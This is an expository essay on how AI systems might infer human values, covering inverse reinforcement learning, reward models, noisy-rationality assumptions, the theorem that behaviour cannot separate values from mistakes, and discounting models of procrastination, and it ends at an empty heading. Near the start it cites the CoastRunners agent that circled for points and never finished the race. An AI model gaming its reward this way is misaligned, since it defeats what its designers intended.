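# Moral questions an AI must settle to learn human values: procrastination, population ethics, and stated versus revealed preferences

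## What a value-learning system tries to infer

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people value from evidence, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer fixed in advance. In a technical report announced in *New report* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, Nate Soares argues for value learning because fixed goals can go badly wrong: a machine acts as its makers programmed it, and the program may be a poor match for what they meant. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a small example of this mismatch from the computer game CoastRunners, where an agent trained to maximise its score went in circles, scored highly, and never finished the race.

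A value-learning system usually tries to infer a reward function, a rule that gives every situation or action a number for how much the person values it. Nobody can observe this function, so engineers have to infer it from what people do and say. To do that, they need a theory of how people's values affect their words and actions.

### Behaviour and judgements

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) sets out the method that works from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour, assumes that it is optimal, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. For example, given a recording of an expert driver parking a car, with the car's position and the movements of the wheel at each moment,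 the algorithm looks for a reward function under which those movements would be optimal. Many reward functions usually fit, so the algorithm needs another criterion for choosing among them.

Inferring values from behavior is attractive because there is so much data. Steinhardt and Evans observe that any record of human conduct could serve, from website logs to history books. But someone has to interpret these records before an algorithm can learn from them. In their example of a cockpit video, someone attacks a pilot, and the pilot hits back by reflex. Whoever writes the software that labels the pilot's actions has to decide whether the blow is evidence of what he values. The learning algorithm cannot correct that decision later, because it never observes what went on in the pilot's head.

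The other approach is to ask people for judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. One neural network fitted a reward function to the answers. A second network learned to maximise that reward, and its new attempts supplied the next clips. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement with no obvious formula.

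Chat assistants learn from the same kind of data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. A reward model, which is a language model with a small addition that outputs a single number, learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. They now combine this with other stages, such as training on rewards from automatic checks of mathematics, but those checks don't help when a question has no right or wrong answer. Lambert regards fitting a reward model and inverse reinforcement learning as the same problem at a high level, though researchers mostly treat them as separate fields.

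### One formula for both

Both kinds of data usually pass through one assumption about people. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write it like this:

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

The probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to exp(β E[U(c)]), where U(c) is the option's value to her, E is the average over the outcomes it might lead to, and β (beta) measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. At β = 1, she chooses an option worth one unit more than its only alternative about 73% of the time, and one worth three units more about 95% of the time. Adding ten to both values doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the values.

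Researchers call this noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality after a formula in physics. For pairs of options, it is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Under this formula, people mostly pick what they value more but sometimes err at random, and the errors become rarer as the gap in value widens. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume a perfectly optimal person, this noisy one, or a close variant. Few people defend the formula as literally true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, presents the version for pairs as a deliberately minimal model that keeps the statistics tractable,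 without claiming that human values really are a single number.

In their own version, Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make some errors however obvious the right answer is. They also note that their formula adds up reward over a clip with no discount for delay, which amounts to modelling a person who does not care when things happen. That is harmless over a two-second clip, but a model of someone who procrastinates has to account for timing.

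### A writer who watches videos

Suppose Ruth is writing a novel. Every morning she plans to work on it that evening, but most evenings she watches videos instead and afterwards says she regrets it. If a system observes thirty evenings and she chooses the videos on 27 of them, the odds are nine to one. With β at 1, the formula therefore gives an estimate that she values watching videos about 2.2 units more than writing. Under that estimate, the three evenings she spent writing count as mistakes.

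If Ruth values the novel more, her 27 lapses are systematic mistakes. Under the formula, the better option always has at least an even chance of being chosen, so random error would produce a record this bad at most about four times in a million. Whatever causes the lapses pushes her in the same direction at the same time of day, and doesn't affect her in the morning when she makes her plans.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make the same point with someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict the smoking very well and still fail to identify what the smoker values. Steinhardt and Evans quantify a case close to Ruth's, in which an invented character, Alice, has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. They fed her choices,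 one day at a time, to a model that assumes random noise. After six days of waiting, the model inferred with high confidence that finishing the paper was worth less to her than the effort. When she did finish, the model's estimate of the paper's value to her returned only to about where it had started, because the model best explained the whole sequence as very noisy.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations, including some of driving, in which the noise assumption made inference much worse when the simulated person had a systematic bias. Assuming the right type of bias often improved inference a lot, even when the assumed strength was wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports better results for the simple formula. It finds that many known biases can be treated as noise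 if the system estimates β from the data, and that the really harmful error is to assume people are more reliable than they are. Estimating β would only partly solve the problem in Ruth's case. A low β guards against overconfidence by treating her evenings as weak evidence about her values, but no positive β would make 27 evenings of videos count as evidence that she prefers to write.

None of this shows that Ruth is making a mistake. She may need the rest after work, and she may have picked up the habit of regret from harder-working friends. Gabriel warns that reliable inference from behaviour may be impossible without controversial assumptions about human rationality, and deciding whether Ruth is making a mistake means making such an assumption.

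### Which of her wants should count

Some questions about Ruth are descriptive. Will she write tomorrow? What would she choose if she had to commit herself at breakfast, or if each video took ten minutes to load? Would she still feel the regret after a month's holiday from the novel? More data or a well-designed experiment could answer all of these. Other questions are normative, meaning that they concern what ought to happen, such as whether the morning plan, the evening choice or the regret at midnight should guide a system meant to help her. Gabriel argues for keeping the two kinds apart because people can be mistaken both in what they do and in what they already believe, so a study of either cannot settle what a machine ought to do. Lambert discusses the same gap as Hume's guillotine, the principle that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is".

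A system that acts on Ruth's behalf still has to take some position, so its designers supply one, knowingly or not. This position is a normative assumption, one that observation cannot supply, about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake. The noisy formula includes the assumption that Ruth values whatever she does most often. Asking her what she values does not remove the need for an assumption, because her reply only shows what she says. Someone must still decide whether that outranks what she does, even if she has a firm view about which of her wants should win.

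This decision is easy to miss because people use the word "preference" in three senses. A stated preference is what someone says she wants, and Ruth says she wants to write. A revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants, and Ruth's choices suggest she wants to watch videos. An idealised preference is what she would want if she had the relevant information and reasoned well. In that case Ruth might write every night, or she might see that the novel is not working and give it up with relief.

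Gabriel criticises each of these as a target for AI. The intentions people express can be misinformed or harmful. Revealed preferences include addictions and the lowered hopes of people who have grown used to deprivation. Idealised preferences avoid some of these errors, but only because someone corrects what people actually want, so the method no longer rests on observation alone. Some errors also remain after the correction, since a fully informed and logical person could still want to harm herself. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that surroundings can stop people from acting on their values. If Ruth shares a noisy flat, how she spends her evenings may reflect the noise more than her values.

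The rater data used to train chat assistants are hard to classify in this scheme. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class a rater's comparisons as stated preferences, yet the formula treats each click exactly as it would treat a choice between writing and watching videos. When a rater picks the more flattering of two answers, her click gives the system some information about her preferences, but it does not show whether she would stand by that choice.

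### What "true preferences plus noise" leaves out

Ruth's trouble is one of the human irregularities that the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong listed in 2016, in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, as hard to capture with a model of true preferences plus noise. Procrastination comes first on his list, and several of the others have a different structure.

Addicts may say that they want to continue and act accordingly, so their words and deeds agree. If they had never started, they might have said, and shown, that they never wanted to. Those preferences conflict with their actual ones, but even a complete record of their lives would not include them. People with unwanted prejudices can treat others unfairly while wishing not to, often without realising it. Their behaviour may be consistent, and they cannot report a conflict they have not noticed.

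Young people do not want the preferences they should expect to have when they are old. A twenty-year-old and a seventy-year-old may both be sincere and well informed, but a system that serves one of them faithfully will sometimes frustrate the other. Armstrong also lists people's tendency to adopt the preferences of their social group, their wish to hold on to certain beliefs, such as religious ones, and the general tension between stated and revealed preferences.

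Armstrong thinks these conflicts can be resolved, but that it is difficult to do so in a principled way from observed behaviour. In one design he examines, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine helps a person and assumes that she knows her true reward function and tries to maximise it. If that assumption is false, the machine could legitimately treat either Ruth's words or her actions as her true preferences, and he finds nothing in the design that favours one over the other.

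Three questions cover most of this range. One, raised by Ruth's case, is whether a procrastinator wants to work or to rest, and how hard a system should push her towards the one she wants. Another is whether words or actions better show what someone values when the two conflict, which arises for addicts and unwilling bigots as much as for writers.

The remaining question, which is not on Armstrong's list, concerns more than one person's values. Gabriel asks whether only people now alive should count, or also those not yet born. A system that helped to plan for the long term would need an answer, and it might also have to rank a future with ten billion very happy people against one with a hundred billion whose lives are merely all right. In Ruth's case there is plenty of evidence, and the dispute is over how to interpret it. But hardly anyone has ever faced a choice between whole populations,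 so there is little behaviour to observe, and the people with most at stake cannot give their opinion because their existence depends on the decision.

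## Why observed behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

Ruth spends her evenings the same way whether she prefers watching videos or prefers writing but gives in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a complete record of a person's behaviour does not determine what that person values. The proof takes two lines. The more disputed part of their paper concerns whether a preference for simple explanations could identify the person's values.

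### The theorem and its proof

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a planner p and a reward function R, whose values here lie between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which lists what the person does in every situation. The planner includes all her skill, bias and forgetfulness. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner produces exactly that policy when given R.

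They then assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The policy also covers speech, since a question about Ruth's novel is a situation and her answer is an action. The observer therefore has nothing left to learn by watching her and only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

The theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π. Ruth's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

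Take the smallest version of her case, with one situation (the evening), two actions, and a Ruth who always watches. Suppose she values either writing more or videos more. Only four planners are then possible:

| Planner | If she values writing more | If she values videos more |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: does what she values more | writes | watches |
| Creature of habit: watches regardless | watches | watches |
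| Contrary: does what she values less | watches | writes |
| Dutiful: writes regardless | writes | writes |

Four of the eight combinations fit the fact that Ruth watches videos. She values writing more in two of them and videos more in the other two. If all eight were equally likely at the start, the chance that she values writing more is one half both before and after observing her. She could value videos more and act rationally, value writing more but have a bad habit, or value writing more and always do the opposite of what she values. The last explanation sounds absurd, but the observation gives no evidence against it. A machine that treated her as rational would queue up the next video, while one that treated her watching as a bad habit might block the site.

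Inverse reinforcement learning has a milder version of this problem, because many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Watching a rational person in enough different environments removes most of that ambiguity, and the rest, such as the choice of scale, is harmless. When the person's planner (how they turn values into actions) is unknown, observing them in more environments may not help.

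### How badly a machine could do

Regret is the value a machine loses by not making the best available choice. Suppose a machine decides how Ruth spends one evening. Its largest possible regret is 2, when it gives her an activity worth −1 and the other was worth 1. If the machine always picks writing, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its regret 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret can still be 1.

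Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about machines that receive corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy π the machine follows,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

Some reward function makes the machine's regret at least half of the worst regret possible under any policy. Observing Ruth does not lower this bound, because every reward function is compatible with her behaviour. The bound is for the worst case and does not measure how likely the bad reward functions are.

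Results of this type are called no-free-lunch theorems. They show that, without assumptions, no method of inference can be guaranteed to do well. This one was not entirely new. In a published review of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) for NIPS, a machine learning conference, one referee pointed out that Everitt's paper already contained the result, and advised putting more weight on the argument about simplicity.

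### The is-ought reading

Armstrong and Mindermann read the theorem as a case of Hume's guillotine, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". They also put the point in terms of probability:

$$P(\pi \mid R)=\sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

An observer needs P(p), the prior probability of each planner, to calculate how probable Ruth's evenings are if she loves writing. Someone has to supply P(p) as a normative assumption. Such assumptions can be about the planner, the reward function or both.

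The comparison with Hume is slightly inexact. Ruth's values could be an ordinary fact about her psychology that does not show in her behaviour. If so, evidence about her thoughts might help identify them, but somebody would still have to decide which of her thoughts express values.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's two authors, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, but that does no harm, because both work equally well for making predictions. Two accounts of Ruth's values can also make identical predictions, but a machine will act very differently depending on which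 one it follows.

A reader's comment under the post gives a more disturbing example. A system might infer that someone who drinks coffee every day doesn't really want it and drinks it because of some limitation. By the same method, it might infer that people want heroin and are mistaken in not trying it, because once they had tried it, they would behave as if they wanted it.

To test whether simplicity can exclude such explanations, Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They then describe three "degenerate" pairs, each of which fits any policy whatever:

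- Ruth follows a fixed script and values nothing. Her planner outputs her policy regardless, and her reward function is zero everywhere.
- Ruth wants everything she does. Her reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and her planner picks the highest number.
- Ruth hates everything she does. Her reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and her planner picks the lowest number.

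If Ruth valued nothing, a machine serving her would have no reason to do anything. If she wanted everything she did, the machine would never correct her. If she hated everything she did, almost any change would count as an improvement.

All three accounts are about as simple as an account of Ruth's behaviour can be. Suppose the shortest program for her complete behaviour is a million bits long, and a small operation, such as applying a planner to a reward function, takes at most a hundred bits. Any compatible pair of planner and reward function yields her behaviour after one such operation, so no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. Each degenerate pair consists of her behaviour plus a few small operations, so it is at most several hundred bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

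Simplicity also fails to separate a reward function from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with R whatever p does with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. Suppose the sensible account is that Ruth loves her novel, plans accordingly each morning, and slips at night. In the opposite account, she dislikes the novel, pursues what she dislikes each morning, and slips at night into something she likes. Both accounts predict everything she does and says, and they are about equally simple because their programs differ by only a couple of signs.

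### Does the choice of programming language matter?

Program length depends on the programming language. Anyone could design a language in which the sensible account of Ruth is the single character 0 and every other account is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the small operations have short programs. Ordinary languages qualify. For example, picking the largest number from a list takes a loop and a comparison. How to define a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem. But a language built to favour the sensible account would not solve the problem of finding that account, because its designer would have to know it already and would be building the normative assumption into the language.

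A more technical worry is that a small difference in length can make a large difference in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation twenty bits longer than another is about a million times less probable. The referee who had mentioned Everitt also complained that the submitted draft put no upper limit on the constant in the argument, and that with a large constant the claim to be "among the simplest" would mean little. The published version defines a reasonable language by a bound on this constant, but leaves the size of the bound to intuition.

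The paper also conjectures that the sensible account is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason to believe this is that real biases are full of arbitrary detail. In anchoring experiments, people looked at the last digits of their social security number, and those digits then affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases has to include such details. Another reason is that the line between bias and value depends on who draws it, so the account contains information that is not in the behaviour. People have also looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one that others accept.

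Even if the conjecture is false, favouring simple explanations doesn't let the observer separate Ruth's values from her mistakes. The shortest program for her behaviour may well compute it from something like goals and habits, but the degenerate pairs can use that same program as a component. Their complexity therefore stays within a few small operations of the sensible account's. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't change this result. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but it would admit new degenerate pairs that spread the complexity between the two.

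### People mostly agree about mistakes

In practice, people routinely judge that someone else has made a mistake. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We assume that the student misjudged how long the work would take, not that they wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline.

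Armstrong and Mindermann use this agreement as evidence for their view. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so if people reach similar verdicts, they must share assumptions that did not come from behaviour alone. But the agreement is far from complete. The paper cites a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically different ways. In a 1974 experiment on a puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also change how people assess their own values.

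### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn how an agent plans instead of assuming it. They simulated walkers on 14-by-14 grids, with rewards or penalties on seven squares of each grid. Some walkers planned perfectly. Others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged their chances of slipping. A neural network learned how the walkers planned. The researchers scored the inferred rewards by the share of the highest possible reward that a perfect planner could earn by following them.

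The method needed either some known rewards or a starting assumption that people are roughly rational. In one version, the network trained on 7,000 demonstrations with the true rewards attached, then inferred the rewards for 1,000 more. It earned 89.5% of the maximum reward on average. In another version, it had no true rewards but began as a copy of a perfect planner, and it earned 86.4%. The same network earned 79.7% with an assumption of noisy rationality throughout, and 67.0% with an assumption of perfect rationality.

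Without known rewards or a rational starting point, the network earned 2.6%, but it was better at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, against 64% for the version that started out rational. This is a practical example of the theorem, since the algorithm had learned to predict the walker's moves but had learned almost nothing about the reasons for them.

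Learning a planner also reduced performance. For a walker who planned perfectly, an exact model earned 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. Better networks could narrow that gap, but the system would still need a starting assumption. Either someone already knows what the person values in some tasks, or the system assumes that she is good at getting what she values. In Ruth's case, assuming she is good at this favours the conclusion that she values the videos more.

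### When the model of the bias is right, and when it is wrong

Irrational behaviour can be informative if the observer understands the irrationality. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a far-sighted driver who merges in the same way whether or not she cares about speed, so her driving reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't. In simulations with small random decision problems, the observer learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one at some strength of every bias tested, except one modelled on people's distorted sense of gains and losses. But treating a biased person as merely noisy sometimes misled the observer so badly that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess.

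These simulations needed invented people because the observer's answer has to be compared with the true reward function, which nobody can look up for a real person. Researchers who tried to measure it would have to assume which biases affected the person's behaviour and answers. The simulations therefore show how much a correct model of bias helps the observer, but they don't show how to tell whether a model is correct.

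*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows how wrong the standard models can be and still give useful answers. A method that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error. The noisy model recovers a reward function with the right best actions as long as the person, in every situation, takes her best actions more often than any others, even if she departs from the formula in other ways. If Ruth values writing more, she breaks this condition, because the action she takes most often in the evening is the worse one.

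Neither model is robust to an error in the discount rate, the rate at which a person gives less weight to later rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in this rate can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function. Suppose someone values tomorrow's rewards at 90% of today's. A loss of 90 today followed by a gain of 100 tomorrow leaves her indifferent, so an observer cannot tell from her behaviour whether her reward function contains such a pair. An observer who assumes 91% would count the pair as a net gain of 1. If both amounts are a million times larger, she is still indifferent, but the false gain is large enough to outweigh everything else.

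This is also a worst case, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid it. It doesn't contradict the simulations in *Human irrationality*, where a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still helped. Approximate models may often work, but the data can't guarantee that they will. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that no realistic model of human behaviour will be entirely free of error.

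### What language models have learned from text

The strongest current reply is that nobody has to write the shared assumptions down. Novels, advice columns and obituaries are full of judgements about who was weak-willed, who was mistaken and who lived well. A large language model trained on enormous amounts of such text may already have learned the assumptions that an algorithm observing Ruth's evenings lacks.

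*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. The economists showed Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories came from 28 templates, with details such as income and age at death varied randomly. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. Before publishing these results, the researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, and told it to answer as an adult American. The model therefore could not have learned the answers from the paper.

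The correlation between two people's choices on the same pair was 0.22, which means they agreed about 61% of the time. The correlation between a person and the model was 0.33 when the model answered at once and 0.36 when it reasoned first. The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Some of this advantage came from the model being more consistent than people, who made the same choice only 74% of the time when they saw the same pair again four weeks later. After adjusting for noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it. The values it put on longer life and on hardship at work were within 50% of the human ones when it answered at once, but further off when it reasoned first.

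The model is impressively good at predicting what people would choose, but it is less clear that its predictions reflect what they value. The adjustment for noise assumes that people follow their true preferences part of the time and choose at random otherwise, so a bias that makes someone choose the same way twice counts as a preference. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether the model recovers preferences or reproduces systematic biases that look like them. The model's predictions also describe the typical American. Giving it a respondent's age, sex, marital status, number of children and even answers to eight questions about her attitudes did not meaningfully improve the results.

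A system that helps Ruth has to work out her own values, and an earlier test suggests that this is harder. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who explain treatments at length, all of whom happen to be in family medicine. An assistant could conclude that she wants explanations or that she wants family doctors. The benchmark deliberately creates this ambiguity by showing a language model 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user who always prefers, say, an option that avoids harm and is formal in style to one that is fair and informal. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose an option that avoids harm but is informal or one that is fair but formal.

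Across nine models, predictions followed the moral value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, and telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33%. Yet when told which values the options embodied, the models matched values to options accurately. Their errors seem to come from failing to infer the values from choices rather than from misinterpreting the values.

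The nine models, among them GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, are well out of date, and current ones may score differently. The user's past choices fit the value and the style equally well, so they cannot show which answer is correct, and the 30% is not an ordinary error rate. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting by the value is not always reasonable. They call the value deeper because, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, they class values as things people want to want on reflection, and style preferences as things people simply want. Treating the deeper want as the better guide is a sensible normative assumption, but they had to supply it themselves.

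Language models can supply much of this. From them, a system could learn that people usually regard missed deadlines as misjudgements, that regret suggests a lapse, and that nobody deliberately pursues what she hates. This is enough to rule out the contrary Ruth and the three degenerate pairs, which watching alone could never do. The theorem still applies, because writing is also behaviour. A system that trusts what people write about mistakes assumes that they are right, and common opinion can be prejudiced or confused.

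Someone also has to choose whose opinion counts when people differ. Most readers might call Ruth a procrastinator while she insists that she needs the rest. Even if a model reports the majority view accurately, it does not follow that this view should overrule hers. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, on an average pair of life stories, one person in five truly prefers the life that the majority rejects. A system that always acted on the majority's preference would fail those people even if it identified that preference perfectly.

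## How to infer what a procrastinator wants

To learn Ruth's values from how she spends her evenings, a system needs a model of how she makes decisions. Economists and psychologists have been building models of procrastination since the 1950s, and most of these describe how people discount later rewards. If Ruth discounts in an unusual way, a system with an accurate model of her discounting could correct for it and infer what she wants.

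### Three discount curves

Let D(t) be the weight that a person gives today to a reward t days away. Researchers mostly use three formulas for it:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Exponential:}\quad & D(t)=\delta^{t}\\ \text{Hyperbolic:}\quad & D(t)=\frac{1}{1+kt}\\ \text{Quasi-hyperbolic:}\quad & D(0)=1,\quad D(t)=\beta\,\delta^{t}\ \text{ for } t\ge 1\end{aligned}$$

Under exponential discounting, every extra day of waiting removes the same fraction of the weight that is left. With δ = 0.9, that fraction is a tenth. The hyperbolic curve, which the psychologist George Ainslie used to explain why people give in to temptation, falls steeply over the first few days and then flattens out. The quasi-hyperbolic curve, which the economist David Laibson applied to saving in 1997, replaces the steep part with a single step: everything later than now is multiplied by β. A β below 1 is called present bias,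 and a smaller β means a stronger bias. (Economists happen to use the same letter as the noisy choice formula, where β measured reliability. From here on it means present bias.)

Evans and colleagues illustrate the hyperbolic curve with money. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so she would rather wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100, although she has learned nothing new.

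An exponential discounter never reverses preferences this way, because bringing both payments a month closer multiplies their values by the same number, which cannot change their order. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that every other discount curve can produce time inconsistency, which means planning one thing and then choosing another without any new information.

### Why Ruth's plan fails in the evening

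Suppose an evening of writing takes Ruth 6 more units of effort that evening than watching videos, and gives her 10 more units of satisfaction the next day. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, so that she gives half weight to everything later than now. When she plans a day ahead, the effort and the satisfaction are both in the future, so writing is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2. On the evening itself, she counts the effort in full, so writing is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1. She watches videos and plans to write tomorrow, which again looks worth 2.

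Her plan reveals almost nothing about the strength of her bias, because she would make the same plan at any β above zero. Her lapse reveals a little more, since she gives in only when 10β is less than 6. An observer who somehow knew the 6 and the 10 could conclude that β is below 0.6.

Ruth's behavior also depends on how she expects to behave later. In 1999 the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin distinguished naive people, who expect to have no present bias in future, from sophisticated people, who predict their own bias correctly. Many people are partially naive, which means they expect some bias but less than they will have. Ruth seems naive, since she makes the same plan every morning. If she were sophisticated, she would either stop planning to write or commit herself in advance, perhaps by leaving her tablet at the office.

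*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows how much this matters with an example about a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. If she is naive, she joins and never exercises. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and doesn't join. If she is resolute, meaning she sticks to her initial preference, she joins and exercises. Her tastes and discount curve are the same in each case, but an observer who ignored her foresight could easily infer three different attitudes to exercise.

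### Consistent people who break their plans

Ruth's evenings also fit a person with no present bias. Suppose she doesn't discount at all, and an evening's writing brings her only 5 units of satisfaction. Writing is then worth −6 + 5 = −1 that evening, as before, so she would choose it just as rarely even if her choices were noisy. It is also worth −1 the day before, so her plans don't reflect a wish to write. Perhaps she likes to think of herself as a novelist, and saying she will write takes no effort.

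Ruth could sincerely plan to write, usually watch videos instead, and still have consistent preferences. Suppose that on one evening in ten she feels inspired and writing is worth 12 more to her than videos, while on the other nine it is worth 1 less. In the morning she can't tell which kind of evening it will be. On average, writing is worth 0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.3 more than videos, so if she has to choose one activity in advance, she sincerely chooses writing. By the evening she knows how she feels, so she watches videos on about 27 evenings out of thirty.

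*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) applies this reasoning to a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen. About half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only a fifth did so when they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again on the day. The paper shows that perfectly consistent people could produce these figures. In the paper's example, a fifth of people have overeaten on the day and badly want something healthy, while the rest slightly prefer the unhealthy snack. In advance, 62% know which group they will be in. The other 38% don't know, and choose the healthy snack because getting the unhealthy one when they badly want the healthy one would be worse than the opposite mistake.

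Strack and Taubinsky prove that an explanation of this kind is always possible for a choice between two options, unless the person reverses her plan every time. Ruth wrote on three evenings, so such an explanation is possible for her. They know of no such experiment that found reversals this complete. But they still take the evidence for present bias seriously, because in most studies people revise their plans towards the more immediately gratifying option, which Strack and Taubinsky think is unlikely to be a coincidence.

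Finishing just before a deadline is weak evidence of procrastination, because waiting also makes sense if some days are more convenient than others. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, compare two people who have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One is consistent and the other has a β of 0.8, and the hassle of paying varies from day to day in a slightly different way for each. On any given day, their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point. More generally, if the chance of finishing rises towards the deadline, the data fit any β, given a suitable pattern of daily hassle. An analyst who guesses that pattern can get a precise but wrong estimate. For a simulated person with no bias, four standard guesses gave estimates of β from 0.56 to 0.82.

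Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, tried adding more deadlines, like the rising penalties on New York parking tickets. In their simulations, the extra deadlines could in principle distinguish present bias from inconvenience, but the differences were too small to detect in practice. They also point out that people sometimes put things off because they forget.

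### Asking for a price

In the version of their paper published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky argue that prices can separate these cases. A researcher could ask Ruth, in the morning and again in the evening, how much of next month's money she would give up to spend the evening writing. To keep her honest, the researcher would sometimes hold her to her answer. If a dollar next month is worth one unit to her, the three versions of Ruth give different answers:

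| Version of Ruth | Price in the morning | Average price in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased (satisfaction of 10, β of 0.5) | $4 | −$2 |
| Idle talker (satisfaction of 5, no bias) | −$1 | −$1 |
| Waiting for inspiration (no bias) | $0.30 | $0.30 |

A negative price means that someone would have to pay her to write. A consistent person's morning price equals the average of her evening prices, because in the morning she already allows for how she might feel later. Only the present-biased Ruth breaks this rule. The method assumes that next month's money is worth the same to Ruth in the morning as in the evening. That is plausible for small sums, but less so for someone who might get an unexpected bill between morning and evening.

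### Paying for commitment

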